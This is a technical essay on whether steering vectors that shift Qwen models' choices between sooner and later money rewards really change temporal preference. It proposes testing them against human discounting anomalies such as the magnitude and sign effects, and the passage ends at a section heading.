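# Using known discounting anomalies to validate steering vectors for temporal preference

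## Steering vectors, discount rates and the proposed test

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour. Some steering vectors change how a model chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger reward later, which is called intertemporal choice. People's intertemporal choices show well-documented irregularities, which economists call anomalies. One proposal is to check the vectors by measuring these anomalies in the model before and after steering, then inferring from the changes what the vector altered.

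An experiment by Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, shows why a check is needed. They asked Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, whether a user should take one sum of money now or another after a delay. Without steering, the model switched to recommending the later sum once it was about 2.67 times the immediate one, on average over delays from an hour to ten years. Adding a vector pointing from short-term toward long-term text lowered the ratio to 1.12, and subtracting it raised the ratio to 8.34.

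The vector may have changed something other than the model's patience, because it came from answers that differed in more than their dates. Long-term answers also tend to be more abstract, more strategic and less urgent, which Mráz and Shenk list as a limitation of their result. A vector that pushed the model toward strategic-sounding answers, or toward the later option regardless of its worth, might have produced much the same three ratios.

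### Adding a direction to the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, processes text through a stack of layers. For each token (a word or a piece of one), it keeps a running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back, and that output stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. Steering is therefore simple to implement, because adding a vector at layer 40 of a 64-layer model changes the input to every later layer.

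To find a vector worth adding, researchers commonly use a difference in means. They run the model on many answers that take a long view and many that take a short view, record the residual stream at one layer, and average each set:

d = μ_long − μ_short

One of Mráz and Shenk's training questions is about developing a roadmap. Its long-term answer describes a position to reach in ten years, and its short-term answer describes what a team can deliver in 30 days. The subtraction roughly cancels what the two sets share, such as topic and grammar, but keeps any systematic difference between them, whether or not the researcher had it in mind.

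*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced an early form of the method, which used the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. The prompts in each pair repeat the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, so they are more tightly controlled than free-text answers would be. One of the seven behaviours they tested, "myopic reward", was a preference for sooner payoffs.

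Steering then replaces the activation h with

h + α d̂

where d̂ is the direction rescaled to length one and α is the steering strength. Here a positive α means toward the long term. The additions need not be small. At Mráz and Shenk's largest strength, 128, the added vector was between 36 and 63 percent as long as the typical activation it altered. Push far enough and the text itself deteriorates, which is why Panickssery and colleagues restricted the range of strengths they used.

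### Reading a direction and intervening on it

Researchers can also use a direction without changing the model. A probe is a classifier that takes the model's activations as input and predicts some property, such as whether an answer is short-term or long-term. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that the probe and the model learn separately, so an accurate probe shows that the information is present but not whether the model uses it. The review includes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property didn't help with the task, and probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations.

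Steering changes a model's activations to test whether its behaviour changes too. The best layer for reading a concept may not be the best layer for steering it. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a smaller Qwen model, probes for temporal preference peaked at layer 26, with 99.2 percent accuracy, while steering worked best at layers 19 to 22 and only weakly at 26.

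Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found directions that identify a concept well but push behaviour the opposite way when added. One vector for wealth-seeking separated positive from negative examples with a score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, yet adding more of it steadily reduced wealth-seeking answers. Myopia was among their five concepts. They searched for such vectors and kept the strongest cases, so we can't infer from these examples alone how common the inversion is. But flipping the sign of suspect vectors improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 comparisons, which suggests that it is not rare. Their vectors act on single attention heads (components within a layer) rather than the whole residual stream, so the result may not carry over directly to the vectors discussed here, but it is still a good reason to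 check the sign by experiment. Steering can also have no effect. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a model can hold a concept in a nonlinear form that a difference-in-means vector fails to shift.

A successful intervention is better evidence than a successful probe, but it does not settle what the vector represents. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) give a short argument for this in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Adding a vector v with a small strength α changes the model's output scores by roughly αJv, where J is the matrix of sensitivities of the outputs to the activations. In large models, J typically sends some directions to zero. Adding any of those directions to v leaves αJv unchanged, so infinitely many vectors have roughly the same effect.

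Their experiments cover five traits, such as politeness and formality, in two models. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector had a negligible effect on the measured trait. In the most striking case, two sentiment vectors from different extraction methods pointed in largely opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54) but gave similar sentiment scores. That could also happen if neither vector changed sentiment much, so the algebra seems to deserve more weight than this example. The algebra also means that a test based on behaviour, including one based on anomalies, can describe how adding a vector changes choices but cannot distinguish two vectors that have the same effect on every prompt.

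*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) concludes that, for mathematical concepts, steering is "at best a weak validation". Its vectors worked only within a narrow range of strengths, and affected the content of the text only where the concept was already relevant. Preferences may be easier to test because a choice between two sums of money gives a clear behavioural readout, but many different changes inside a model could alter that choice.

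### Discount rates, indifference and anomalies

Saying what it would mean for a vector to change patience requires a measure of patience. In the simplest theories, a chooser multiplies each reward by a weight that shrinks with delay and takes whichever product is larger. Exponential discounting makes the value of an amount A after a delay t

V = A e^(−rt)

so that every extra day removes the same fraction of the value. Hyperbolic discounting, the usual model for people, has instead

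V = A / (1 + kt)

With a hyperbolic curve, the proportional loss per day is large at first and shrinks as the delay grows. Below, "discount rate" refers to the constant k, which is low for a patient chooser. Whether the hyperbolic curve also fits language models is still an open question.

Suppose a chooser with k = 0.005 per day is offered 100 dollars now or 150 dollars in a year. The denominator is 1 + 0.005 × 365 = 2.825, so the later reward is worth 150 / 2.825, or about 53 dollars, and the chooser takes the 100. At k = 0.001, the later reward would be worth about 110 dollars, and the chooser would wait. The two options are worth the same at k ≈ 0.0014. Rios-Sialer and colleagues estimated discount rates below 0.005 for the language models they tested and about 0.013 for people. At the human rate, the later reward would be worth about 26 dollars.

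With k at 0.005, the later sum would have to be 282.50 dollars to match 100 dollars now. The ratio of the two sums, 2.825, is the indifference multiplier, which is how many times larger the later reward must be for the chooser to find both options equally attractive. Under hyperbolic discounting, the multiplier M at delay t equals 1 + kt, so if the delay is known, the discount rate can be calculated as k = (M − 1)/t.

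The choice of curve matters a great deal at long delays. An exponential chooser who needs the same multiplier as this hyperbolic chooser at one year would need roughly 32,000 at ten years, while the hyperbolic chooser would need 19.25. Mráz and Shenk did not assume either curve. At each delay, they offered later sums from 1 to 100 times the immediate one and estimated the multiplier from the share of answers that chose the immediate sum. The multiplier of 2.67 in their unsteered condition is a geometric mean over twelve delays, so it does not translate into a single k.

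People discount large sums less steeply than small ones. Benhabib et al. (2009) call this the magnitude effect and trace its documentation to work by the economist Richard Thaler in 1981. Neither formula captures it, because the amount A drops out of the indifference multiplier, so someone who needs 150 dollars in a year to give up 100 now should need 1,500 to give up 1,000. Suppose instead that a person is indifferent between 100 dollars now and 150 in a year, and also between 1,000 now and 1,150 in a year. The smaller pair implies a k of about 0.0014 and the larger pair about 0.0004, so no single discount rate fits both.

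An anomaly is a regular pattern in choices over time that a single constant discount rate cannot produce. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time discounting and time preference*, review the anomalies and stress throughout that time preference is distinct from the many other considerations that influence these choices. That distinction makes anomalies useful for interpreting a steering vector, because the vector could affect them as well as the overall level of patience.

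### Construct validity and the proposal

Psychologists faced a similar problem with personality tests. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they learn they have failed an exam. The correlation shows that the test predicts sweating, but it doesn't establish that the test measures proneness to anxiety. The test might measure academic ambition instead, since ambitious students might sweat too.

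In the example, the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and with how badly electric shocks disrupt thinking, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The first two correlations are consistent with the scores measuring anxiety, and the near-zero ones count against their measuring ambition. Construct validity is the degree to which such evidence supports reading a measure as the quantity it is named after. Cronbach and Meehl hold that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws connecting it to observations and to other constructs. Successful predictions from that network support the interpretation but never prove it, so the construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct.'"

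They also consider interventions, including one similar to steering. Suppose coaching raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test. There is some reason to think the test measures intellectual functioning if the pupils' intellectual work in school also improves, but little reason if only their scores rise. Adding a vector to a model is a little like coaching, and a lower indifference multiplier on one set of money questions is a little like a higher score.

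Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, added the requirement that a measure be distinct from measures of other traits, as well as agree with different methods of measuring the same trait. Their example of a failure is a test of social intelligence. Its memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching part of a test of general mental alertness. The scores depended more on the kind of task than on any separate social ability. Similarly, if researchers assess a steering vector only with questions about money now or later, the shift in answers may reflect the question format rather than a change in temporal preference.

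A horizon direction is a steering vector built to separate short-term from long-term content. By these standards, if it represents patience, steering with it should lower the discount rate across several kinds of question, leave choices unchanged when delay has no bearing on them, and affect the anomalies as a changed discount rate would. The proposed test checks the last of these requirements.

The experimenter adds the steering vector at a range of strengths. At each strength, the model faces matched choices whose differences should not matter to a chooser with one constant discount rate, such as the same offer in small and large sums. The experimenter estimates a discount rate from each version and compares the rates to see whether steering reproduces or erases the discounting anomalies seen in people. The experimenter also checks whether the pattern of changes distinguishes patience from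 a surface feature of the text, such as a strategic tone or a later date.

Nobody appears to have published the full test as of December 2026, but much of the data for the magnitude effect may already exist. Mráz and Shenk multiplied both sums in each offer by factors from 0.3 to 8, so a choice between $30 now and $45 later also appears as $800 now or $1,200 later. They then pooled the sizes to compute their indifference multipliers. Splitting the same answers by size would show whether the unsteered model has a magnitude effect and what the vector does to it.

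## The horizon directions found so far

Researchers published three detailed studies of horizon directions in 2026. Mráz and Shenk used one to change a model's choices between sums of money. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the parts of a smaller model that turn a stated time horizon into a choice. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk measured how seven models represent the length of a wait. Justin Shenk co-wrote all three, and most of the models are from the Qwen3 family, so agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than independent replication would be.

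### Building a vector from answers

Mráz and Shenk wrote two sets of questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer. The answers to the 500 explicit questions contain overt time markers, such as 30 days and ten years in the roadmap example. The 300 implicit questions avoid time words. For example, in a question about what comes first when a system fails, the short-term answer is to contain the damage before it spreads, and the long-term answer is to redesign the architecture so that the failure does not recur. The researchers built their vectors from 400 explicit questions and kept the other 100 and all the implicit questions for testing.

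They averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of an answer and took the difference in means at each of seven layers, from 24 to 48 in steps of four, which gave seven vectors. Used as probes, the vectors at best classified 96 percent of the held-out explicit answers and 77 percent of the implicit answers correctly. Logistic regression, which fits a dividing line directly, reached 99 and 83.5 percent. Some of the drop on the implicit answers probably comes from their lack of time vocabulary, though they may also just be harder to classify.

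In the first steering experiment, the model had to choose between two answers to a question, presented in random order. The researchers added the vector at the last token of the prompt and at every generated token, with strengths from 2 to 128 in each direction. The effect was largest at layer 44. Without steering, the model chose the long-term answer on 76.8 percent of the held-out explicit questions. This fell to 33.7 percent at a strength of −128 and rose to 93.1 percent at +128. On the implicit questions, the rate of long-term answers differed by 36.5 percentage points between the best strengths in the two directions.

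As a control, they added random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to the horizon direction. These moved the choice rate by at most 5.6 points, so the main result does not come merely from disturbing the model. But the control provides little evidence about what the horizon vector represents. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the direction for any particular writing style, as well as to the direction for time. A vector for strategic-sounding prose would therefore probably also have moved the choice rate more than the random vectors did.

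### The effect on money choices

The money task is further from the training material. Mráz and Shenk combined eight ratios of the later sum to the immediate one (1, 1.01, 1.1, 1.5, 2, 5, 10 and 100) with twelve delays from one hour to 3,650 days and eight amount scales, which put the immediate sum between $30 and $800. This gave 768 answers for each layer and strength.

To estimate the indifference multiplier M at a delay t, they pooled the eight amount scales and found the share q of answers that took the immediate sum at each ratio. Then

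ln M(t) = Σ wᵢ q(mᵢ, t)

where mᵢ is a tested ratio and wᵢ is the width of the stretch of the logarithmic scale that lies nearest to it. If the model always takes the immediate sum at ratios up to 2 and always waits at 5 and above, this gives M = √(2 × 5), or about 3.16. The method tolerates some inconsistent answers, but it is coarse at the top. With no tested ratio between 10 and 100, a model that would switch at 12 and a model that would switch at 90 both get an estimate of about 31.6.

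The average multipliers of 8.34, 2.67 and 1.12 come from layer 40, at strengths of −128, 0 and +128. At those strengths, the model chose the later sum in 36.3, 54.7 and 80.4 percent of answers. Most of the change came at long delays. At ten years, the multiplier under negative steering was more than 56 times the multiplier under positive steering. This is a lower bound because the estimate cannot exceed the largest ratio in the grid, and at −128 the model chose the immediate sum in every valid answer, even when the later sum was 100 times larger.

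These figures give rough discount rates. A ratio just above 56 implies a ten-year multiplier of about 1.77 under positive steering. If the hyperbolic formula holds, k is then about 0.00021 per day at +128 and at least 0.027 at −128, more than 120 times higher. The steering effect also grows with delay roughly as it should if steering changes k, since almost any plausible k gives a multiplier close to 1 at one hour. A push of constant size toward the immediate sum would have raised the multiplier at short delays too.

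The positive-steering figures are consistent with a single discount rate. A constant k of 0.00021 implies an average multiplier of 1.12 over the twelve delays, which matches the reported value. But an exponential curve through the same ten-year point implies 1.11, and two summary numbers are a weak test of either curve.

The comparison between layers is less clear. The table shows the effects on the held-out explicit questions and on the money task. The multipliers come from a repeat of the money task in which Mráz and Shenk sampled five answers to each prompt. The unsteered multiplier in that repeat was 3.22.

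| Layer | Gap in long-term choices, text questions (points) | Multiplier at −128 | Multiplier at +128 | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 23.9 | 8.48 | 1.63 | 5.2 |
| 28 | 25.3 | 10.95 | 1.46 | 7.5 |
| 32 | 37.6 | 15.20 | 1.10 | 13.8 |
| 36 | 37.5 | 12.08 | 1.12 | 10.8 |
| 40 | 28.0 | 7.84 | 1.18 | 6.6 |
| 44 | 59.4 | 10.08 | 2.36 | 4.3 |
| 48 | 25.7 | 15.11 | 2.09 | 7.2 |

Layer 44 has the largest effect on the text questions and the smallest on money. If every vector changed one quantity that governed both tasks, the layers should rank in roughly the same order on both, as layers 32 and 36 do. The layer 44 vector seems to change answers about roadmaps and priorities in a way that carries over poorly to offers of money. This is only weak evidence of a dissociation, because the two columns use different scales and partly different steering strengths.

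Random vectors had a noticeable effect on the money task. Across layers, the multiplier at −128 was 0.39 to 1.69 times the multiplier at +128 for the random vectors, and 4.55 to 14.46 times for the horizon vectors in the main run. At the 0.39 extreme, adding the random vector gave a multiplier about 2.6 times as large as subtracting it did. The horizon vectors clearly had a larger effect, and always in the expected direction. But only one random vector was tested per layer, so it is hard to say how large an accidental effect could be.

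### Patience or a way of answering

Long-term answers differ from short-term ones in style as well as in time frame, so Mráz and Shenk allow that their vector may steer "a broader short-term/long-term answer register". On this answer-register hypothesis, the vector carries a style of answering that usually goes with long-term content. They take the result on money as evidence that the vector at least partly carries intertemporal preference. That seems fair, since a choice between $30 now and $45 later leaves little room for a strategic tone. The style could still affect the model's answer, however, because the model is advising a user, and "be patient and take the larger sum" is the kind of thing a prudent adviser says.

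Another of their experiments fits the register reading somewhat better. They steered the model while it wrote travel itineraries for 180 requests from a planning benchmark, and counted how many commonsense checks the plans passed. Moderate positive steering raised the pass rate, while negative steering and very strong positive steering lowered it. A more systematic style might improve an itinerary, but there is no obvious reason a lower discount rate would, because the request contains no reward to wait for. The researchers did not identify which checks changed, so other explanations remain possible.

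Rios-Sialer and colleagues wanted to keep time words out of their vector, so they trained it on implicit pairs in ten categories, including tactical versus strategic, react versus anticipate, and fix versus build. In one pair, an organisation can focus on firefighting and troubleshooting or on building its culture and capabilities. Two language models checked the pairs for differences in length, formality and sentiment. But without time words, the remaining contrast is very nearly one between a reactive and a strategic style.

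They tested this vector on 20 held-out questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer. The average difference in log probability between the two answers rose from 0.17 without steering to 1.39 at layer 22 and strength 50. This is about a 3.4-fold increase (e^1.22) in the odds of the long-term answer, from roughly 1.2:1 to 4:1. The answers differ in their time frame but don't quantify the trade-off between reward and delay, so the result shows a shift toward long-term content but doesn't give a discount rate.

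Rios-Sialer and colleagues also let the steered model write freely in response to 13 prompts, such as a request for advice for a team with a major organisational problem. Positive steering added words like "resilient" and "future-ready", while negative steering produced advice to remain calm and take immediate steps. Another language model rated each text from −10 for short-term to +10 for long-term. At layer 19 and strength 50, positive steering raised the average rating by 2.3 and negative steering lowered it by 5.7. However, under the rating instructions, immediate triage counted as a sign of a short horizon and systemic redesign as a sign of a long one, so a change of style alone would have produced much the same ratings. The researchers acknowledge that their vector may contain features that merely correlate with temporal preference.

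Gupta and Shenk tried to remove the style from the training text. In their explicit set, a neutral sentence such as "The household should allocate funds to emergency savings" has one phrase added, either "this afternoon" or "in five years". They told the model that generated the sentences not to use words such as "urgent", "crisis", "strategic" and "sustainable". Deleting the added phrase restored the neutral sentence exactly in about 97 percent of cases. After removing duplicates, they had 7,469 explicit sets of sentences and 6,397 implicit ones, which name an activity whose duration must be inferred from general knowledge.

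This is the tightest contrast of the three, but it has drawbacks. Telling a household to save this afternoon is still more urgent than telling it to save in five years, whichever words the sentence avoids. A probe can also succeed by recognising the time phrase. In all seven models, the explicit probes reached their best accuracy at an earlier layer than the implicit ones, and in the small model Gemma2-2B they did so at layer 1. A vector made this way could well carry the date expression itself, which might push a model toward whichever option has the later date. That later-option bias would be another alternative explanation to patience. Tightening the contrast to exclude either style or vocabulary may therefore let in the other.

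Attitudes to risk are a further complication. Rios-Sialer and colleagues expect temporal preference to interact with representations of risk, emotion and urgency, and list these interactions as future work. A promise of money in ten years is less certain than money now. A vector that made the model less sensitive to the risk of non-payment would therefore lower the indifference multiplier, especially at long delays, without changing the model's temporal preference.

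### From a stated horizon to a choice

Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers. Their most direct method was activation patching. They took two prompts that led the model toward different choices, copied the activation of one component from the first run into the second, and measured how far the choice moved:

recovery = (y_patched − y_second) / (y_first − y_second)

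Here y is the difference between the model's scores for the two options. A recovery of 0 means the copied activation had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the first run's preference. A reverse test measured how much a foreign activation disrupted the original preference.

The prompts ask the head of a household to choose between, for example, $20,000 in six months and $500,000 in ten years. Some add a time horizon, such as an instruction to pick whatever gives the greatest benefit within eight months. Across 71 pairs of prompts, the most important component was layer 24's attention block (attention blocks move information between tokens). Replacing its output produced 0.56 of a full disruption, and no other component exceeded 0.5. Layer 21's attention block and the feed-forward blocks of layers 31 and 35, which process each token separately, came next. Two gradient-based analyses and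 a set of linear probes also pointed to layers 17 to 35.

That region covers more than half of the network, so the agreement on it is less impressive than the agreement on layer 24. The region may also not be specific to preferences. In another experiment, the model only had to say whether a goal, such as cooking a warm dinner or becoming a top chef, was short-term or long-term. The attention block of layer 24 was again the most important one, although the task involved no reward and no choice between options. The researchers could also use layers 19 to 31 to detect, with about 95 percent accuracy, whether a chain of arithmetic contained earlier errors. The direction for errors was close to perpendicular to the temporal one, so the two need not interfere. But a vector that works in these layers may be acting on something other than temporal preference.

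The study collected activations from 4,588 prompts, with stated horizons from one second to five centuries, and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations varied most. The horizons lay in order from short to long along one axis, but the axis was unstable. Short horizons had negative values at some positions in the prompt and positive values at others. The axis became stable only at the end of the user's turn.

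At the marker that closes the user's turn, the activations were still ordered by horizon, and prompts that would lead to long-term and short-term choices overlapped. Three tokens later, at the word that opens the assistant's turn, the two kinds of prompts had separated into distinct groups. Between those tokens, the outputs of the attention blocks shifted from being ordered by horizon to being grouped by choice, mainly in layers 18 to 24. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the model converts a graded horizon into a binary preference at these tokens and layers.

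The evidence for this step is mostly correlational. One token later, the two groups are already separable at layer 0. The model can hardly have compared the offers after a single layer, but it may have collected surface features of the prompt that predict its choice. Some of the separation at later layers may come from these features too. It is also unclear how much the stated horizon determines the choice, since about half the time this model picks an option that cannot pay out before the deadline.

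If Qwen3-32B makes its choices in the same sequence, the conversion from horizon to choice would be largely over by the last prompt token, which is where Mráz and Shenk started adding their vector in the money experiment. The vector might then act directly on the choice instead of on the model's representation of the delay. The effect grows steeply with delay, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, in which the push is the same for every offer. A push that affected the choice only when the model was already close to undecided would be harder to rule out.

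The patching results also bear on why Rios-Sialer and colleagues could read temporal preference best at layer 26 but steer it best at layers 19 to 22. They inserted the same vector, taken from the layer 26 probe, at different layers with the same strength. But residual stream activations grow with depth. In Qwen3-4B, a close relative of their model, Gupta and Shenk found that typical activations were about 90 times longer at the last layer than at the first. At layer 26 the vector is therefore smaller relative to the activations than at layer 20, so it would have less effect there even if the layers did the same job. This growth can't easily explain the whole gap, because at strength 50 the score falls abruptly from 1.39 at layer 22 to 1.14 at layer 23.

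### Logarithmic encoding and curved paths

To study in more detail how models represent waiting time, Gupta and Shenk wrote sentences about an awaited event in ten versions that differed only in the wait, from "tomorrow" to "in five hundred years". At each layer, they averaged the activations for each version and projected the averages onto the direction a probe had found to separate long from short horizons. The position on this axis rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of days. Averaged over layers, the logarithmic fit explained between 90.5 and 95.4 percent of the variance, depending on the model. The distance on the axis from one day to a week is therefore about the same as from one year to seven.

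The ten versions are almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so it is difficult to exclude the possibility that the models might only represent the order of the horizons. The logarithm of the days and the rank from 1 to 10 correlate at 0.995, so the two accounts predict nearly the same positions. The logarithmic fit was better in 97.4 percent of the comparisons, but the average margin in each model was between 2.6 and 4.8 on a scale where Gupta and Shenk required 6 for decisive evidence. Two curves that are more flexible than the logarithm, and that flatten at horizons of several centuries, beat it by more than 6 in every model, but flexible curves have an advantage on this criterion when each fit has only ten points. The models' representation of the horizon seems roughly logarithmic, with some flattening at the far end.

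A logarithmic sense of time could by itself produce hyperbolic discounting. Suppose that a chooser experiences a delay t as ln(1 + at), where a is a constant, and discounts this experienced time at a constant rate ρ. The value of an amount A is then

V = A e^(−ρ ln(1 + at)) = A / (1 + at)^ρ

With ρ = 1, this is the hyperbolic formula with k = a. Gupta and Shenk measured representations of time, not choices between rewards, so their results don't show whether models choose in this way.

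The same algebra gives a hint about how the vector in the money task works. Moving a fixed distance along a logarithmic axis multiplies the time it represents by a fixed factor. If positive steering made the model treat a 30-day delay as 300 days, the model should become less willing to wait, but Mráz and Shenk found that it became more willing. So their vector probably does not stretch the delays in the offer. It could instead lengthen the period over which the model judges outcomes, lower the discount rate, or change the style of the advice.

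A model also does not necessarily use the representation that a probe finds. Gupta and Shenk ranked attention heads in two ways: by how well a probe could read the horizon from them, and by how much the output changed when a head's activation was replaced. In the explicit condition, the two top-ten lists had no heads in common in six of the seven models. In Llama-3.1-8B, moving activations along the temporal axis had almost no effect on the output. Gupta and Shenk could not tell whether this was a real property of the model or a fault in the run.

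They agree with Rios-Sialer and colleagues about the shape of the representation more than their recommendation of straight-line steering might suggest. They drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the ten horizons and found that it was about three to six times as long as the straight line between its ends, averaged over each third of the network. A path can bend this much and still advance steadily in one direction, as a spiral staircase does when it rises. So the regular logarithmic pattern on a single axis is compatible with the curved geometry that Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe.

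Whether the curvature matters for steering is still an open question. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that it does, because their model's text became incoherent at a strength of 60, perhaps because the straight vector had moved activations too far from the curve. But any large enough vector can make a model incoherent, so this is weak evidence about curvature. Gupta and Shenk compared the two paths directly by moving activations from the short-horizon end to the long-horizon end, once in a straight line and once along the curve, and scoring how natural the intermediate states were. In 9 of 14 combinations of model and question type, the scores differed by less than 0.0005. The curve did better in three of the others, including one where it did much better, and the straight line did slightly better in two.

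This supports straight-line steering over moderate distances. However, the naturalness score depends on a linear probe at the final layer, so it misses changes to the text that don't affect the probe's output. Both paths also stop at the long-horizon end, whereas the other two studies add vectors of increasing length that may go well beyond it. When testing for discounting anomalies, that is a reason to give more weight to results at small steering strengths than to results at the largest ones.

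### What the money grid can test

The existing answers from Mráz and Shenk are best suited to testing the magnitude effect. Splitting the answers by offer size gives each condition 96 at each of eight scales, enough to compute separate multipliers for offers that start at $30 and offers that start at $800.

The spacing of the tested ratios limits how small a magnitude effect can be detected. Suppose that at a delay of one year, the model starts choosing the delayed sum when it is 1.45 times the immediate sum for small amounts and 1.15 times for large ones. Both thresholds fall between the tested ratios of 1.1 and 1.5, so both would appear as 1.28. If the threshold for small amounts were 1.6 instead, the two would appear as 1.73 and 1.28. Combining the delays helps because the threshold crosses different ratios at different delays. Strong steering could also hide a magnitude effect. At +128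 the multipliers are close to 1 for most delays, and at −128 the ten-year multiplier is at its maximum, so there may be no room left to measure a difference at either extreme.

The grid also contains a check for later-option bias. In 96 of the 768 offers in each condition, the later sum equals the immediate one. Even a very patient model has no reason to advise waiting for the same money, but a model strongly biased toward the later option might. Researchers would need to look for this in the choices themselves, because the published multipliers would hardly show it. The equal offers cover so little of the logarithmic scale that advice to wait in all of them would lower the multiplier by only half a percent.

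The existing data cannot test the other classic anomalies. Every sooner option in the grid is "now", so the data cannot show what happens when both rewards are delayed further by the same amount. The twelve delays trace a discount curve, but a rate that falls with delay could reflect either the distance of the reward or the length of the interval, which are the same when every interval starts today. All the outcomes are gains, so delayed payments cannot be compared with delayed debts. Every delay is also expressed as a duration. Mráz and Shenk preferred "in 365 days" to "in a year" to avoid calendar associations, which made sense for their purpose but leaves no dates to compare with durations. Testing these anomalies would require new offers, but the seven vectors could stay the same.

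## The classic discounting anomalies in people

Economists and psychologists have tested people for discounting anomalies using many kinds of offers. *Anomalies in Intertemporal Choice* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1992) describes several departures from the standard theory and proposes a model to explain them. Later researchers have added more. Seven of these anomalies can be tested with questions short enough to put to a language model.

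Each version of a matched choice is a frame. The frame gap is the difference between the natural logarithms of the discount rates estimated from two frames. A gap of zero means the frame made no difference, and a gap of 0.7 means one rate is about twice the other.

The broadest evidence comes from *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin et al., 2022), which tested five of the seven anomalies on 13,629 people in 61 countries and found all five in every country. Americans began with a hypothetical choice between $500 now and $550 in a year, and people elsewhere saw sums worth a similar share of local income. The study reports the percentage of people who showed each anomaly, which depends heavily on the offers. A person counts only if their preference switches between two particular offers, so the percentages miss smaller shifts in the same direction.

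### Small sums and large sums

In 1981 Thaler asked people what later payment would be as attractive as a smaller sum now. For a one-year wait, the typical answers were $60 instead of $15, $350 instead of $250, and $4,000 instead of $3,000. These indifference multipliers of 4, 1.4 and 1.33 correspond to hyperbolic discount rates of about 0.0082, 0.0011 and 0.0009 per day. The frame gap between the smallest and largest sums is 2.2, of which 2.0 lies between $15 and $250.

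In *Time and Outcome Framing in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, Scholten and Read (2013) call the magnitude effect probably the most robust anomaly in intertemporal choice. Yet only 13.8 percent of participants in the 61-country study showed it, the lowest rate among its four main anomalies. The size of the offers may explain the low rate. The American version compared $500 with $5,000, and Thaler's respondents discounted $250 and $3,000 at similar rates. Mráz and Shenk's offers, which start between $30 and $800, cover more of the range in which people's discounting changes with the amount.

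One explanation lies in the value function v, which gives the worth of a sum at the moment someone receives it. Suppose that a fraction D of this worth survives the wait. Someone is then indifferent between a smaller, sooner sum x_S and a larger, later sum x_L when

v(x_S) = D v(x_L)

Ordinary diminishing returns do not produce a magnitude effect. For example, if v(x) = x^a, the multiplier x_L / x_S equals D^(−1/a) regardless of the size of the sums. The effect requires that doubling a large sum increase its value by a larger factor than doubling a small sum does.

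A fixed cost of waiting, such as the bother of keeping track of a payment, would also explain the magnitude effect. A cost of $34 with D at 0.81 reproduces Thaler's answers for $15 and $250, and gives about $3,750 for $3,000, which is fairly close to the actual answer. The effect would then be compatible with a single discount rate, although $34 is a large fixed cost for a $15 payment.

In Scholten and Read's tradeoff model, people weigh the extra money against the extra time instead of discounting each reward separately. If the delayed reward is 1.5 times the immediate one, the extra money is $50 on an immediate $100 and $500 on an immediate $1,000. The wait is the same in both cases, so waiting looks better when the amounts are larger.

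People don't seem to regard the magnitude effect as a mistake. When Frederick and Read asked people about $10 and $1,000 in close succession, the discount rates for the two sums differed more than when people were asked about each sum separately. If people had seen the difference as an inconsistency, they would presumably have tried to reduce it.

### Receiving and paying

People discount gains more than losses, a pattern called the sign effect. In a typical test, people choose between receiving $100 today and $150 in a year, and between paying $100 today and $150 in a year. According to Scholten and Read, someone who finds the two receipts equally attractive will usually prefer to pay the $100 today. They require 50 percent interest to wait for money but will not pay 50 percent to postpone a bill. Thaler asked people how much they would pay on an imaginary traffic ticket if they could put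 off the fine for three months, a year or three years. Their answers implied much lower discount rates than their answers about gains did.

The effect replicates well. Scholten and Read cite five earlier studies that found it, and 40.1 percent of participants in Ruggeri and colleagues' study showed it. It was the most common anomaly in 49 of that study's 61 countries.

Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, is an obvious explanation that works only in some models. If people discount each payment and compare the results, the extra weight λ appears on both sides of λv(x_S) = λDv(x_L) and cancels. It does not cancel in the tradeoff model, where people weigh money against time. Suppose someone would wait a year for $100 only if they got $50 extra. If losses count double, each extra dollar they pay hurts twice as much, so they would pay only $25 extra to postpone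 a $100 bill for a year.

Loss aversion can't be the full explanation. It can reduce the value of postponing a loss but cannot make that value negative, and in many experiments a substantial share of people would rather take a loss immediately than postpone it. A dislike of having an unpaid debt would explain why they want to pay at once. A low discount rate would not produce this feeling about the waiting period.

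### A wait before both options

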